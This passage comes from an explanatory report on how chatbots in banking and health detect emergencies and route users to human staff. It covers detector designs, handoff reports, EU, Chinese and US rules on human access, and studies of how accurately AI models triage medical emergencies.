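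In a live comparison with the old system, the classifier detected escalations half a second faster, cut the cost of each resolved conversation by about 3%, and let Fin resolve more conversations. The classifier handles 90% of cases, with accuracy above 98%. The other 10%, mostly very long or complex conversations, go back to a general model.

These figures support the claim that a company can build and tune a detector separately, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect emergencies. Accuracy counts every correct decision, including easy decisions to continue the conversation. If 5% of conversations needed a person, a classifier that never escalated would be 95% accurate. Intercom's categories also include anger and requests for a person, both of which are poor guides to urgency. A bank could write a guideline about customers who are being told to move money, but the classifier would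 have to match it to a brief mention of the fraud team. A general model with the same guideline in its prompt would face much the same task. Intercom's engineers still send the hardest conversations to a general model because it handles them better.

### Fixed rules that decide after a model has proposed

Another approach lets the model recommend a handoff but leaves the decision to ordinary code. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service system in live use that works this way. On each turn, a language model identifies what the customer wants and may signal that a person is needed. The software then searches a library of approved answers and checks which business rules apply to the customer. In a second call, a language model uses the results to recommend answering, asking for clarification or handing off.

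After every turn, the code updates a record of clarifications and requests for a person. A fixed policy determines from that record whether the handoff goes ahead, so one word like "agent" does not automatically trigger a handoff. When the topic changes, the code resets the record so details from one problem do not affect the next.

This design helps a regulated body because the same record always leads to the same decision. The system also logs each step, so an auditor can trace a missed handoff to the model's proposal or to the rule. With a single model and a prompt, the auditor would have only the reply and perhaps the model's explanation of it.

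But a rule can also block a correct proposal. Rho-Bank's requirement that a customer ask four times for a person would keep someone who mentions a danger once from being handed over. Resetting the counters between topics could similarly hurt the bank customer if the software treated her aside and her question as separate topics. A bank could avoid this by letting some signals, such as a third party directing a payment, override the counters.

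How well the handoffs work in practice is unknown. In a review after launch, Wu and colleagues judged 89.52% of the new system's results correct, compared with 79.00% for the one it replaced. They scored whole sessions and did not measure the accuracy of handoffs separately.

*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), a design for patients who have left hospital, applies fixed rules first. Messages about chest pain, severe bleeding, a severe allergic reaction or suicidal thoughts go straight to a clinician, and no language model writes a reply. This removes the risk that a fluent answer will delay emergency care, but it relies on the patient mentioning something on the list. The rules might miss a man who writes that his arm has felt heavy since breakfast, and they would miss the bank customer, whose message contains no fact that she recognises as alarming.

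### A monitor that scores every turn

Several health companies run a monitor in the background of every call. Their own web pages describe the designs but are not evidence of how well they work. Infinitus' *Introducing Clinical Escalations* describes an observer that gives each turn one of five severity levels, based on a priority index that American nurse call centres use. The observer takes earlier turns into account, so a call about a prescription refill can become an emergency when the patient mentions two hours of chest pain. Once a call reaches the highest level, it stays there. A patient who plays down the pain a minute later therefore can't lower the score, but a false alarm at that level also lasts for the rest of the call.

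Amigo's *Safety Triage* describes a similar monitor with scores from 0 to 3. A general model looks for signs of suicide risk, domestic violence or a bad reaction to a drug, including indirect signs such as giving away possessions or sudden calm after distress. It considers the last ten turns by default. A health service can also let weak signals add up, so that three mild concerns in a row trigger action when one alone would not. This helps catch dangers that emerge slowly, which a detector reading one message at a time would miss.

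The monitor runs alongside the main model so that callers do not have to wait for it. If it does not finish in time, the agent answers without it. This is reasonable for an ordinary sentence but would be a mistake for an action that the bank cannot undo. The current version of Polaris treats the two differently. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes more than thirty models that supervise the main one, including some that decide on escalation, and slower checks that pause the agent before sensitive actions. A bank could likewise let the chatbot keep talking until the monitor finishes, but make the tool that raises the customer's limit wait for the result.

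What a monitor detects matters as much as how often it runs. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes Alibaba's customer service agent, which has one monitor for frustration and other negative emotions and another for changes in what the customer wants. Either can transfer the chat to staff. The first would miss the bank customer because she is not upset. The second might detect her problem if it had been set up to treat a question about limits differently after a phone call from the fraud team.

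### What a handoff has to carry

Once a detector fires, the member of staff needs enough information to act. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on the original goal word for word, what the agent has done and tried, the reason for the escalation and the evidence for it, the saved state of the task, and a next step labelled as a suggestion. This list suits an agent that is stuck. The bank customer's original goal was a higher limit, so her handoff should instead open with what she said that triggered the detector, quoted word for word. It should also include what the chatbot has already told her, or the member of staff may contradict it.

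A handoff report is also more useful if it shows how reliable each item is. *StrokeGuard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that guides a bystander through checks of a patient's face, arms and speech. The app uses video when it can but accepts a written description if recording fails, and its report shows the clinician which of the two each finding is based on. A description can never overwrite a completed video result. The part of the app that answers questions such as how to hold the phone can read the record but cannot change it. Yang and colleagues tested the app only in simulated emergencies and mainly measured user ratings, so it is still unknown whether clinicians act better on such reports.

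A bank could apply the same principle, because what the customer typed, what the bank's systems show and what the model has inferred are different kinds of evidence. For example, the bank's records show that no payment has left the account, but the model has inferred that the caller is a criminal. Even if that inference is likely to be right, the colleague taking over should be able to distinguish it from the recorded fact at a glance.

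In Wu and colleagues' system, staff see the customer's question, the conversation, the chatbot's attempted answer and the material it found. They can mark what the chatbot should have found, and the company uses those marks to improve the search and the model. Each handoff can also supply a test case. On the phone, staff can check an alarm before acting on it. Amigo's *Monitoring and Alerting* describes operators who first listen to a call and take it over only if they judge that they are needed. This takes time but spares the caller an unnecessary interruption.

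### When nobody is on duty

Even perfect detection achieves little if no one receives the alert. Amigo's software checks whether an operator is available and, if not, records the event, makes the agent more cautious and marks the call for later review. That may be enough for a mild side effect at midnight, but the bank customer's savings would be gone before the review began.

The detector can still be useful at such times if the bank lets it block actions as well as call staff. It could freeze her limit and hold large transfers until staff return. Infinitus lets its clients choose what an alarm triggers, including a warm transfer, a place in a queue for a nurse or a prompt to call 911, so a clinic could plan for the hours when its nurses are off duty. Such a plan matters most for the design that bypasses the language model and sends urgent patients straight to a clinician, because if no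 clinician is available, the patient might get no reply.

Many systems have no way to bring in a person. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) reviewed 49 studies of medical agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. They gave full marks for human involvement only if a person could approve, stop or redirect the agent while it was working. Six systems, including Polaris, met that standard, one met it partly, and 42 (about 86%) had no such checkpoint.

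The figure needs careful interpretation because many of the 49 were research prototypes never used with patients. Only 11 fully implemented any patient interaction or monitoring. Some searched for new drugs or assigned billing codes, and a program that suggests molecules to a chemist does not need a way to hand patients over to a nurse. The studies are also old by the standards of the field. Still, the review supports one part of the view, that a capable agent does not come with a route to a person unless someone designs one.

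### Detectors miss cases too

The main objection to all these designs is that a detector adds another point of failure, and that staff may relax because they trust it. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner is a prominent example of a separate safeguard with its own problems (see the section on medical emergencies). The best evidence on the objection comes from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Ash's conversational model, which Slingshot trained for this work, can offer crisis resources itself. A separate classifier reads the user's messages independently and can display a banner with the same kind of help.

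To find cases the classifier had missed, the researchers ran another language model over every conversation and sent clinicians the ones that this model flagged and the classifier had not. The clinicians confirmed that the user had spoken of suicide or self-harm in 80 of them. The classifier had detected another 456 of the conversations that the model flagged. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier caught only about 85% of the genuine cases (456 out of 536).

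In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the conversational model had already given the user crisis resources. The remaining three involved self-harm but not suicide. One user had described a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the conversational model used the earlier description to interpret them and responded.

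The conversational model caught cases that the classifier missed, which a supporter of the first view could fairly cite as evidence. But the two layers failed on different conversations, so together they missed far fewer than the classifier did alone. The study does not report how often the conversational model would have failed in the 456 cases that the classifier caught, so it does not show how much the classifier adds. Ash's model also had special training that a bank's general model lacks, so a bank should not assume that its own would have stepped in 77 times out of 80.

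Whether a second layer reduces misses depends on how the bank connects it. Areias and colleagues, Amigo, and Ash's classifier all use a cascade, in which a second model must confirm the first one's alarm. If each stage catches 95% of real cases and their errors are unrelated, the pair catches only about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). A cascade therefore reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Ash's two main layers work in parallel, so either can act alone. If each missed 10% of cases and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 1%. If they failed on the same conversations, the second layer would catch no additional cases. Shared failures are more likely when the same model writes the replies and checks the alarms, as GPT-5-chat did in half of Areias and colleagues' test.

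Parallel layers can also give the user conflicting messages, as supporters of a single model warn. Slingshot accepts that its banner may appear while the chatbot calmly discusses something in the user's past. Areias and colleagues avoid this by passing the detector's result to the chatbot, which writes a single reply to the customer. This makes the two parts less independent, because the chatbot can follow the protocol badly.

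An alarm log records only the cases that a detector noticed, so a bank would also need to have people read a sample of ordinary conversations. Stamatis and colleagues did this with 600 conversations chosen at random. Clinicians found six with signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. However, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. A bank where only one chat in a thousand is urgent would have to read about 6,000 to find six urgent ones. Proving that detection works is therefore possible but expensive, whether the bank uses a separate detector or relies on its prompt.

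Reading more chats would not reveal emergencies that customers never mention. If the bank customer had left out her aside and asked only about her limit, a second model would have read the same harmless sentence as the first.

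## The view that people need a guaranteed route to a human

The third view is that access to a person should not depend on what a machine detects, because a detector can only use what people write. The bank would offer a way to reach staff in every conversation, and its software would have to connect any customer who asks for a person without first judging whether they need one.

Supporters of this view can accept that detectors are useful. Their main concern is that when software wrongly classes a case as non-urgent, the customer is harmed and can only complain to the same program. A guaranteed route is also easier to check. An inspector can open the chat, ask for a person and time the wait, whereas finding out how many emergencies a detector misses means reading thousands of ordinary conversations.

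European Union law includes a limited version of this idea for financial services. China and several American states instead require providers of companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, to detect and respond to crises.

### The European right to ask for a person

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as online or by telephone. Member states had to pass national laws implementing it and apply them from 19 June 2026. Article 16d, in the text published by the Council of the EU, gives consumers "a right to request and to obtain human intervention" when a firm deals with them through automated online tools. The right applies before the consumer signs a contract and "in justified cases" afterwards. The help must be in the same language as the firm's pre-contract information.

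The recitals, which explain a law's purpose but create no duties of their own, mention chatbots and automated advice. They describe the help as free and available during the firm's business hours. Their examples of justified cases after signing are contract renewal, major difficulties for the consumer and a need for further explanation of the terms.

Consumers have a right to "obtain" a person, so a firm cannot comply just by logging their requests. Rho-Bank's rule that a customer must ask four times would be hard to defend. The firm also bears the burden of proof, so it would need records showing that people who asked for a person got one. Another article requires each country to act against at least one of three manipulative practices, one of which is repeatedly asking consumers to make a choice they have already made. That article covers interfaces used to conclude contracts, but a chatbot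 that keeps offering its own help to someone who wants a person does something similar.

The right is limited because it belongs to an article on "adequate explanations", which are meant to help people understand a product before they buy it. Where another EU law already has rules on such explanations, those rules apply instead. The European Parliament and Council give the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance as examples, so the right may not cover some of the largest financial decisions people make.

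Existing customers have less protection too. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* says that when a contract consists of an initial agreement followed by a series of operations, such as a bank account with its deposits and withdrawals, the new provisions apply only to the initial agreement. If the bank customer lived in the EU, changing her payment limit would probably count as running an existing account, so she would have to argue that hers was a justified case after signing. The imminent loss of her savings is surely a major difficulty, but she could make that argument only if she knew about the fraud.

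Ireland has written the right into national law. According to Arthur Cox (2026), an Irish law firm, the country missed the December 2025 deadline for passing its rules and planned not to exceed the minimum in areas such as language and manipulative design. The regulations were signed on 30 June 2026, eleven days after they should have been in force, according to Matheson's *Ireland’s new distance financial services rules*. They add a new part to the Consumer Rights Act 2022. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes the result as a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot, and advises firms to give chatbot users a clear path to staff and to train the staff who will handle these requests.

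In the Law Society of Ireland's *Stronger protection comes in for financial-product purchases*, the Irish finance minister, Simon Harris, justifies the change by arguing that people who buy online should have the same protections as people who buy in person. That reason has little to do with emergencies. In a branch, a customer can always turn to somebody at a desk. The Directive restores some of that for online customers, but the person they reach has a duty to explain a product, which is a different job from noticing that a customer is being robbed.

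### China's draft and final rules

China's rules, as first drafted, included both a duty to detect a crisis and a guarantee that a human would respond. 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the draft on 27 December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under Article 11, once a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

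The regulator and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The final measures dropped the draft's requirement that a human take over. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所), translates the provider's duty as intervening with necessary measures, such as offering assistance, and promptly contacting the guardian or emergency contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the duty in the same way, as does *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), an essay in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报) by Cui Jingzi, a legal scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology who worked from the Chinese text. Reports from the time of the draft, such as Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*,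 describe the human intervention requirement, which never became law.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, in force July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | If the user explicitly raises it, a human takes over and the provider contacts the guardian or emergency contact | If the user clearly shows it, the provider intervenes and contacts the guardian or emergency contact |
| Serious risk to the user's money | A prepared reply with comfort and sources of professional help; for older users, also a message to the emergency contact | The same intervention and contact as for suicide |
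| Who must name a guardian or emergency contact | Minors and older users | All users |
| What the provider's safety assessment covers | Detection, emergency response and human takeover | Detection, emergency response and intervention |
| Customer service | No express exclusion | Excluded unless it involves continuing emotional interaction |

Even the draft did not give users a right to a person on request. A person would have taken over only if the software recognised the crisis. The final measures allow providers to use staff, but a provider could also comply with an automated reply and a message to a relative. A takeover duty would have been expensive for the largest services, which would have needed trained people on duty at every hour. Doubao, the most popular Chinese assistant, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026.

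The row on money matters most for the bank customer. Latham & Watkins' summary treats major property loss as an example of a life-threatening situation, but the Japanese translation lists it as a separate trigger that covers losses the user is facing as well as those already suffered. That closely fits her situation. If she mentioned the phone call to a companion app and the app recognised the danger, its provider would have to step in and contact somebody she trusts. The measures place no such duty on her bank's chatbot, because they exclude ordinary customer service.

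The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft might cover only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final text settles much of that question, though a general assistant can still become a companion through the way people use it. A companion service that also deals with health or finance must follow the rules of those sectors too.

A provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a modest fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has suffered. Regulators can also order it to stop offering the service, which is a more serious threat to a large company. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, Doubao and its rival Qwen closed their user-built characters around the day the rules took effect. The crisis duty was probably not the only reason, since the rules also restrict emotional dependence,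 but the closures show that a company may withdraw a service instead of building the safeguards for it.

### Crisis protocols in American states

American states have passed narrower laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires operators to maintain protocols against producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to disclose that the user is talking to an AI when a reasonable person might think otherwise. New York's law focuses on detecting suicidal thoughts, referring users to crisis services and reminding them that the companion is a computer. According to Just Security, Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, with extra protection for minors against manipulative design.

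Most of these duties end in a referral. An operator in New York can comply by detecting the risk and telling the user whom to contact, and nobody has to check whether the user makes contact. A referral costs little and works at any hour. A crisis line number is enough for some people, but it may do nothing for someone who has already decided not to call.

辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, finds that the California and New York laws rest on different assumptions about users than the Chinese draft does. In this account, American law lets adults decide what kind of relationship they want with a machine and intervenes only at extremes such as suicide. Chinese law treats users as vulnerable within such a relationship and regulates its design from the start. This difference helps explain why California and New York enforce their duties mainly after something has gone wrong, through lawsuits and attorney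 general action, while China requires a safety assessment before launch.

Neither approach covers most regulated conversations. California's law, like China's, leaves out chatbots that businesses use only for customer service. The bank customer's protection therefore depends on her bank's general duties.

### General duties on banks and on high-risk AI

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, issued guidance in 2021 that describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. Under the guidance, firms should understand what these customers need, and staff should be able to recognise signs of vulnerability. The authority's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products on sale, goes further by requiring firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm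 and to provide support that meets customers' needs.

These rules specify results and let the bank choose the method. It could use a prompt, a detector, a button for reaching staff or all three, but it would have to show that customers were well served. This flexibility suits a technology that changes every few months, but it gives customers nothing definite to ask for. If a chatbot raised a customer's limit after she mentioned the fraud team, the bank would struggle to call her loss unforeseeable, since banks publish warnings about this trick. However, that argument would help her only after the money was gone.

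Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the staff who oversee AI systems. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, resisting the habit of trusting their output, and being able to override or stop them. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. A chatbot that decides how urgently a patient needs emergency care could fall under the article, while one that answers questions about payment limits probably would not.

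Even where Article 14 applies, it gives the patient no right to speak to anyone. A hospital could comply by having a trained employee supervise the system from another room. The obligation was due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved that year to postpone it for the listed uses until 2 December 2027.

### People who do not know they should ask

The bank customer would ignore a button for reaching the fraud team because she believes she is already on the phone with them. A patient who thinks the ache in his arm is a strained muscle would likewise see no reason to ask for a nurse. A right to reach a human on request helps people who know or suspect they are in trouble, but when nobody has named the emergency, the people in it are often unaware of it.

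Supporters can reply that the right is meant to work alongside detection. Suppose a detector catches a share *d* of urgent conversations, and a share *r* of the people it misses would ask for a person if asking were easy. The share who reach someone is then

*d* + (1 − *d*)*r*.

If *d* is 85%, about the best that Ash's classifier can have managed, and *r* is 20%, the total rises to 88%. With no detector and the same *r*, only 20% reach a person. The 20% is invented for illustration, and the real figure among missed cases could well be lower. People who realise they are in danger are more likely to say so, and the detector will already have caught many of them. If the figure is lower, the right would add least in the cases where detection is weakest.

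The bank could protect its customer better by requiring a member of staff to speak to anyone who raises a limit and then tries to send most of their savings to a new account. She would then reach a person even if she didn't ask for one and the model misread her message. The rule would also delay people who are buying a car or paying a builder, so the bank would have to apply it only to payments large enough to justify the interruption.

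Another difficulty is that Article 16d sets no limit on how long the consumer may wait, and the recitals let firms restrict help to business hours. If everyone who is annoyed about a fee asks for a person, someone in danger may wait longer than they would have without the right. The bank could answer urgent cases first, but it would then depend on the quality of its detector to recognise them. A guaranteed route also needs enough staff, and without a legal standard for waiting times, the bank decides how many to provide and therefore how useful the right is.

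### When nobody invited the human

Takeovers that the user hasn't asked for raise a privacy objection, since some people confide in a chatbot because no person is listening. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), a report for the overseas edition of People's Daily, quotes a Chinese schoolchild who likes talking to AI because there is no fear of blame. If a stranger suddenly joined that conversation, the child might feel betrayed, even if the stranger was kind and the danger real. Users who expected a takeover could also stop mentioning the thoughts that trigger it, which would make detection harder. The Chinese measures have been in force for less than five months, too short a time to tell whether this is happening.

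The duty also affects people who are never in a crisis. A provider that must contact someone in an emergency has to collect the contact's details in advance. 钟 found that several companion apps now require adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's telephone number. To detect a crisis, the provider must also examine every user's state of mind. When the draft appeared, The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* called this a new layer of psychological monitoring. Cui argues in 法治日报 that providers should collect this information only to protect users. Otherwise, Cui warns, safety could become a pretext for gathering more, and a measure meant to protect people's rights would violate them.

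Dropping the human takeover may not have made China's rules less intrusive. A call to a parent or partner reveals the user's secret to someone in their life, while a trained employee who joined the chat would be a stranger. For a teenager who is afraid of a parent, or an adult whose partner is violent, the emergency contact may be part of the danger. The crisis article requires privacy to be protected as a general condition but lists no exception for such cases. An employee who took over first could at least ask whether it was safe to call.

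The provider can soften the intrusion by telling users at the start when a person might step in, so that nobody confides under a false impression. Where time allows, it can ask first, as the Washington operators did before they transferred a caller from 911 to 988, and take over without consent only when there is an immediate danger to life. Cui proposes a similar scale, with reminders and adjustments for lesser risks and outside contact only in extreme situations, so that ordinary emotional conversations are not interrupted.

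Cui also wants people to review the software's judgements so that false alarms don't lead to unjustified restrictions, but reviewers have to read private conversations to check them. OpenAI already uses such reviewers. According to Just Security, OpenAI's systems and trained staff may alert the linked parents of a teenager in acute distress and, in rare cases, the police. The user may never see the reviewer, which makes the review less disruptive than a takeover but harder to notice or contest.

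The privacy objection is much weaker at a bank. Customers already expect staff to have access to their accounts, so an employee joining a chat about a payment limit is not unusual, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of their time. A health service is closer to the companion apps, because a patient may tell a chatbot something they have never told a doctor. The case for asking before a person joins is stronger there, and so is the case for a visible button, since a patient who presses it has chosen to involve a person.

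## How well models recognise medical emergencies

A patient who does not realise he needs a nurse depends on the software to notice. The best evidence on whether models can do this comes from medicine, because doctors already have urgency scales that researchers can use to mark a model's answers. Most tests use vignettes, which are short written cases with an agreed correct answer.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later, and reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. According to Pulse, a British news site for health professionals, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product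 and that the company continuously updates the model. Other researchers then tested other models on the same cases and found very different under-triage rates.

### How the ChatGPT Health test worked

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 medical specialties, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They presented each of the 60 versions in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses.

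Every prompt asked ChatGPT Health for a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters. A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. It also told the model to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. Half of the vignettes had one correct letter, and for the other half either of two neighbouring letters was acceptable.

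On the vignettes with one correct letter, ChatGPT Health was much more accurate in the middle of the scale than at either end. It was right in 93% of responses to cases that could wait weeks and 77% of responses to cases that needed a doctor within two days, but in only 35% of responses to cases the patient could monitor at home and 48% of responses to emergencies. When it was wrong about the home cases, it was too cautious and usually recommended a routine appointment, but it never sent these patients to the emergency department. When it was wrong about emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

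### The four vignettes behind the 52%

The 52% figure represents 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes, each presented in 16 ways. The vignettes covered only two illnesses. One patient was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

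The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists the under-triaged responses for each vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 15 of 16 responses without test results and 13 of 16 with them. It under-triaged the diabetic patient in none of 16 responses without test results and five of 16 with them. The asthma patient therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses.

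Before publication, one of the journal's referees wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the variations had little effect on the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the product 960 times. For the same reason, the 64 emergency responses are closer to four observations than to 64.

In response to the referees, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses in the main test would have made the under-triage rate 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose. The contrast between the illnesses is more informative, because ChatGPT Health handled emergencies with well-known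 symptoms but often failed when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress.

The model's explanations suggest that it had often detected the danger. In one asthma response, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted this because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In several ketoacidosis responses, it named the condition correctly but treated normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. This may be why it handled the diabetic patient worse with test results than without them. To fix these failures, a hospital would have to change what the model recommends when a patient is stable but getting worse. Further training on asthma would help little.

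The confidence ratings would not have helped a hospital find the errors. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and even this small difference disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also reports high confidence ratings on all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. A service that called in a nurse only when the model's confidence was low would have missed these emergencies.

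### When friends or family play down the symptoms

In half of the prompts, the patient passed on somebody else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Ramaswamy and colleagues call this anchoring, after the human tendency to give too much weight to the first judgement people hear. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, anchoring raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240).

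The study's abstract reports this rise of ten percentage points as an odds ratio of 11.7, which sounds more dramatic. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another. The raw counts give a ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is higher because the statistical model compares versions of the same vignette with one another. The published ratio is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 3.7 to 36.6.

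The effect also seems less dangerous than it first appears. Of the 32 recommendations that changed with an outside opinion, 30 were still acceptable to the physicians. Of all 40 changes, including the eight without an outside opinion, only 21 were towards less urgent care. Changes in both directions are unsurprising, because some of the outside opinions raised a false alarm instead of offering reassurance. Among urgent and emergency vignettes with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly fewer with an outside opinion (15 of 112) than without one (20 of 112), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

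These results suggest that a relative's reassurance can change the recommendation in a borderline case, but they give no evidence that it made ChatGPT Health miss clear emergencies. Another model was less robust in the replication described below.

### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard, a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues first noticed a problem with it in the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results.

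They then wrote five more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, for a total of seven scenarios, 14 vignettes and 224 responses. The banner appeared at least once in four of the 14 vignettes. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" because they appeared more often for patients who had named no method of suicide than for those who had.

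Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had named a method and 23 of 96 when the patient had not. All 16 came from the man with the pills, and all 23 came from one other patient, whose antidepressants had failed. Two scenarios are only weak evidence that the banner favours lower-risk patients in general, but they do show that it was unreliable, since doctors can't use a normal blood test to predict whether someone will take an overdose.

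The chatbot did better than the banner in the case of the 27-year-old. With or without the blood tests, its advice was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. So a separate detector failed on a message that the main model handled acceptably, as sometimes happened with Ash's classifier.

### How the answer format changes the result

David Fraile Navarro, a health researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, and three colleagues suspected that much of the 52% came from the exam-like prompt. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they tested general models directly. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with opposite overall results.

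In one test, five models answered 17 new scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. They answered them under the exam rules and again as ordinary patient messages with no rules. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% with the ordinary messages. The largest effect came from a separate experiment on an asthma case, which kept the medical content the same and changed only the form of the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 rose from four to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from six to 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts in both formats.

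The asthma result shows that making a model answer with a letter can hide advice it would otherwise give. The overall gain of 6.4 points is harder to interpret, because the ordinary messages also came without a system prompt and some contained fewer details. The new scenarios also differed from the originals. For example, the diabetic patient had gone three days without insulin and was far more obviously ill.

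The second study avoided most of these problems by using the 60 original vignettes. Six models answered each one in four formats. A language model rewrote the vignettes as patient messages without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites and had eight replaced.

| Message | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
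| Original wording | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models did slightly worse when they answered in free text, and best when they had to answer a natural message with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdraw their earlier suggestion that natural conversation corrects the models' failures. The last column, which matters most for the dispute, shows that with the original prompts the six models under-triaged in 16.7% of their responses to emergencies, all for the asthma patient without test results. The rate was 50%, close to the original headline figure, when the same models answered patient-style messages in prose.

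The comparison with ChatGPT Health needs care, because the Sydney group used only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. On the versions used for the four emergency vignettes, ChatGPT Health had missed one in four. Its accuracy across all 60 vignettes was 80.0%, about the same as the other models'. The other models probably did somewhat better on the emergencies, but four vignettes are too few to say by how much.

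Every free-text answer scored as missing an emergency recommended seeing a doctor the same day. The four-letter scale has no option for that advice, because it goes straight from "within 24–48 hours" (C) to "now". The two language models that converted the answers into letters usually chose C. A physician who checked 23 of the free-text answers considered 20 safe. On 15 disputed answers, this physician's own choice of urgency fell within the official range only six times. Some of the measured error is therefore disagreement between doctors, but one physician's opinion of a small, deliberately difficult sample cannot establish that the official answers are wrong.

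The Sydney study doesn't show that the models are reliable either. The models gave a new response for each format, so the researchers could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how they scored it. The results also suggest that outside opinions may anchor a model's advice. Claude Opus 4.6 sent the diabetic patient without test results to the emergency department in all eight versions with no outside opinion, but in only one of the eight with an outside opinion. GPT-5.2 sent the patient there in all 16. These were single attempts at one vignette, but it described a clear emergency, the kind of case in which ChatGPT Health had seemed unaffected by anchoring.

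The wording of the instructions also mattered. In a final experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious an illness is from how soon someone must see it. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, up from 86.7% when asked only for a letter, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. They ran each case only once, but a hospital that copied another hospital's successful prompt could get worse triage if it used a different model.

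### Why conditional advice is hard to score

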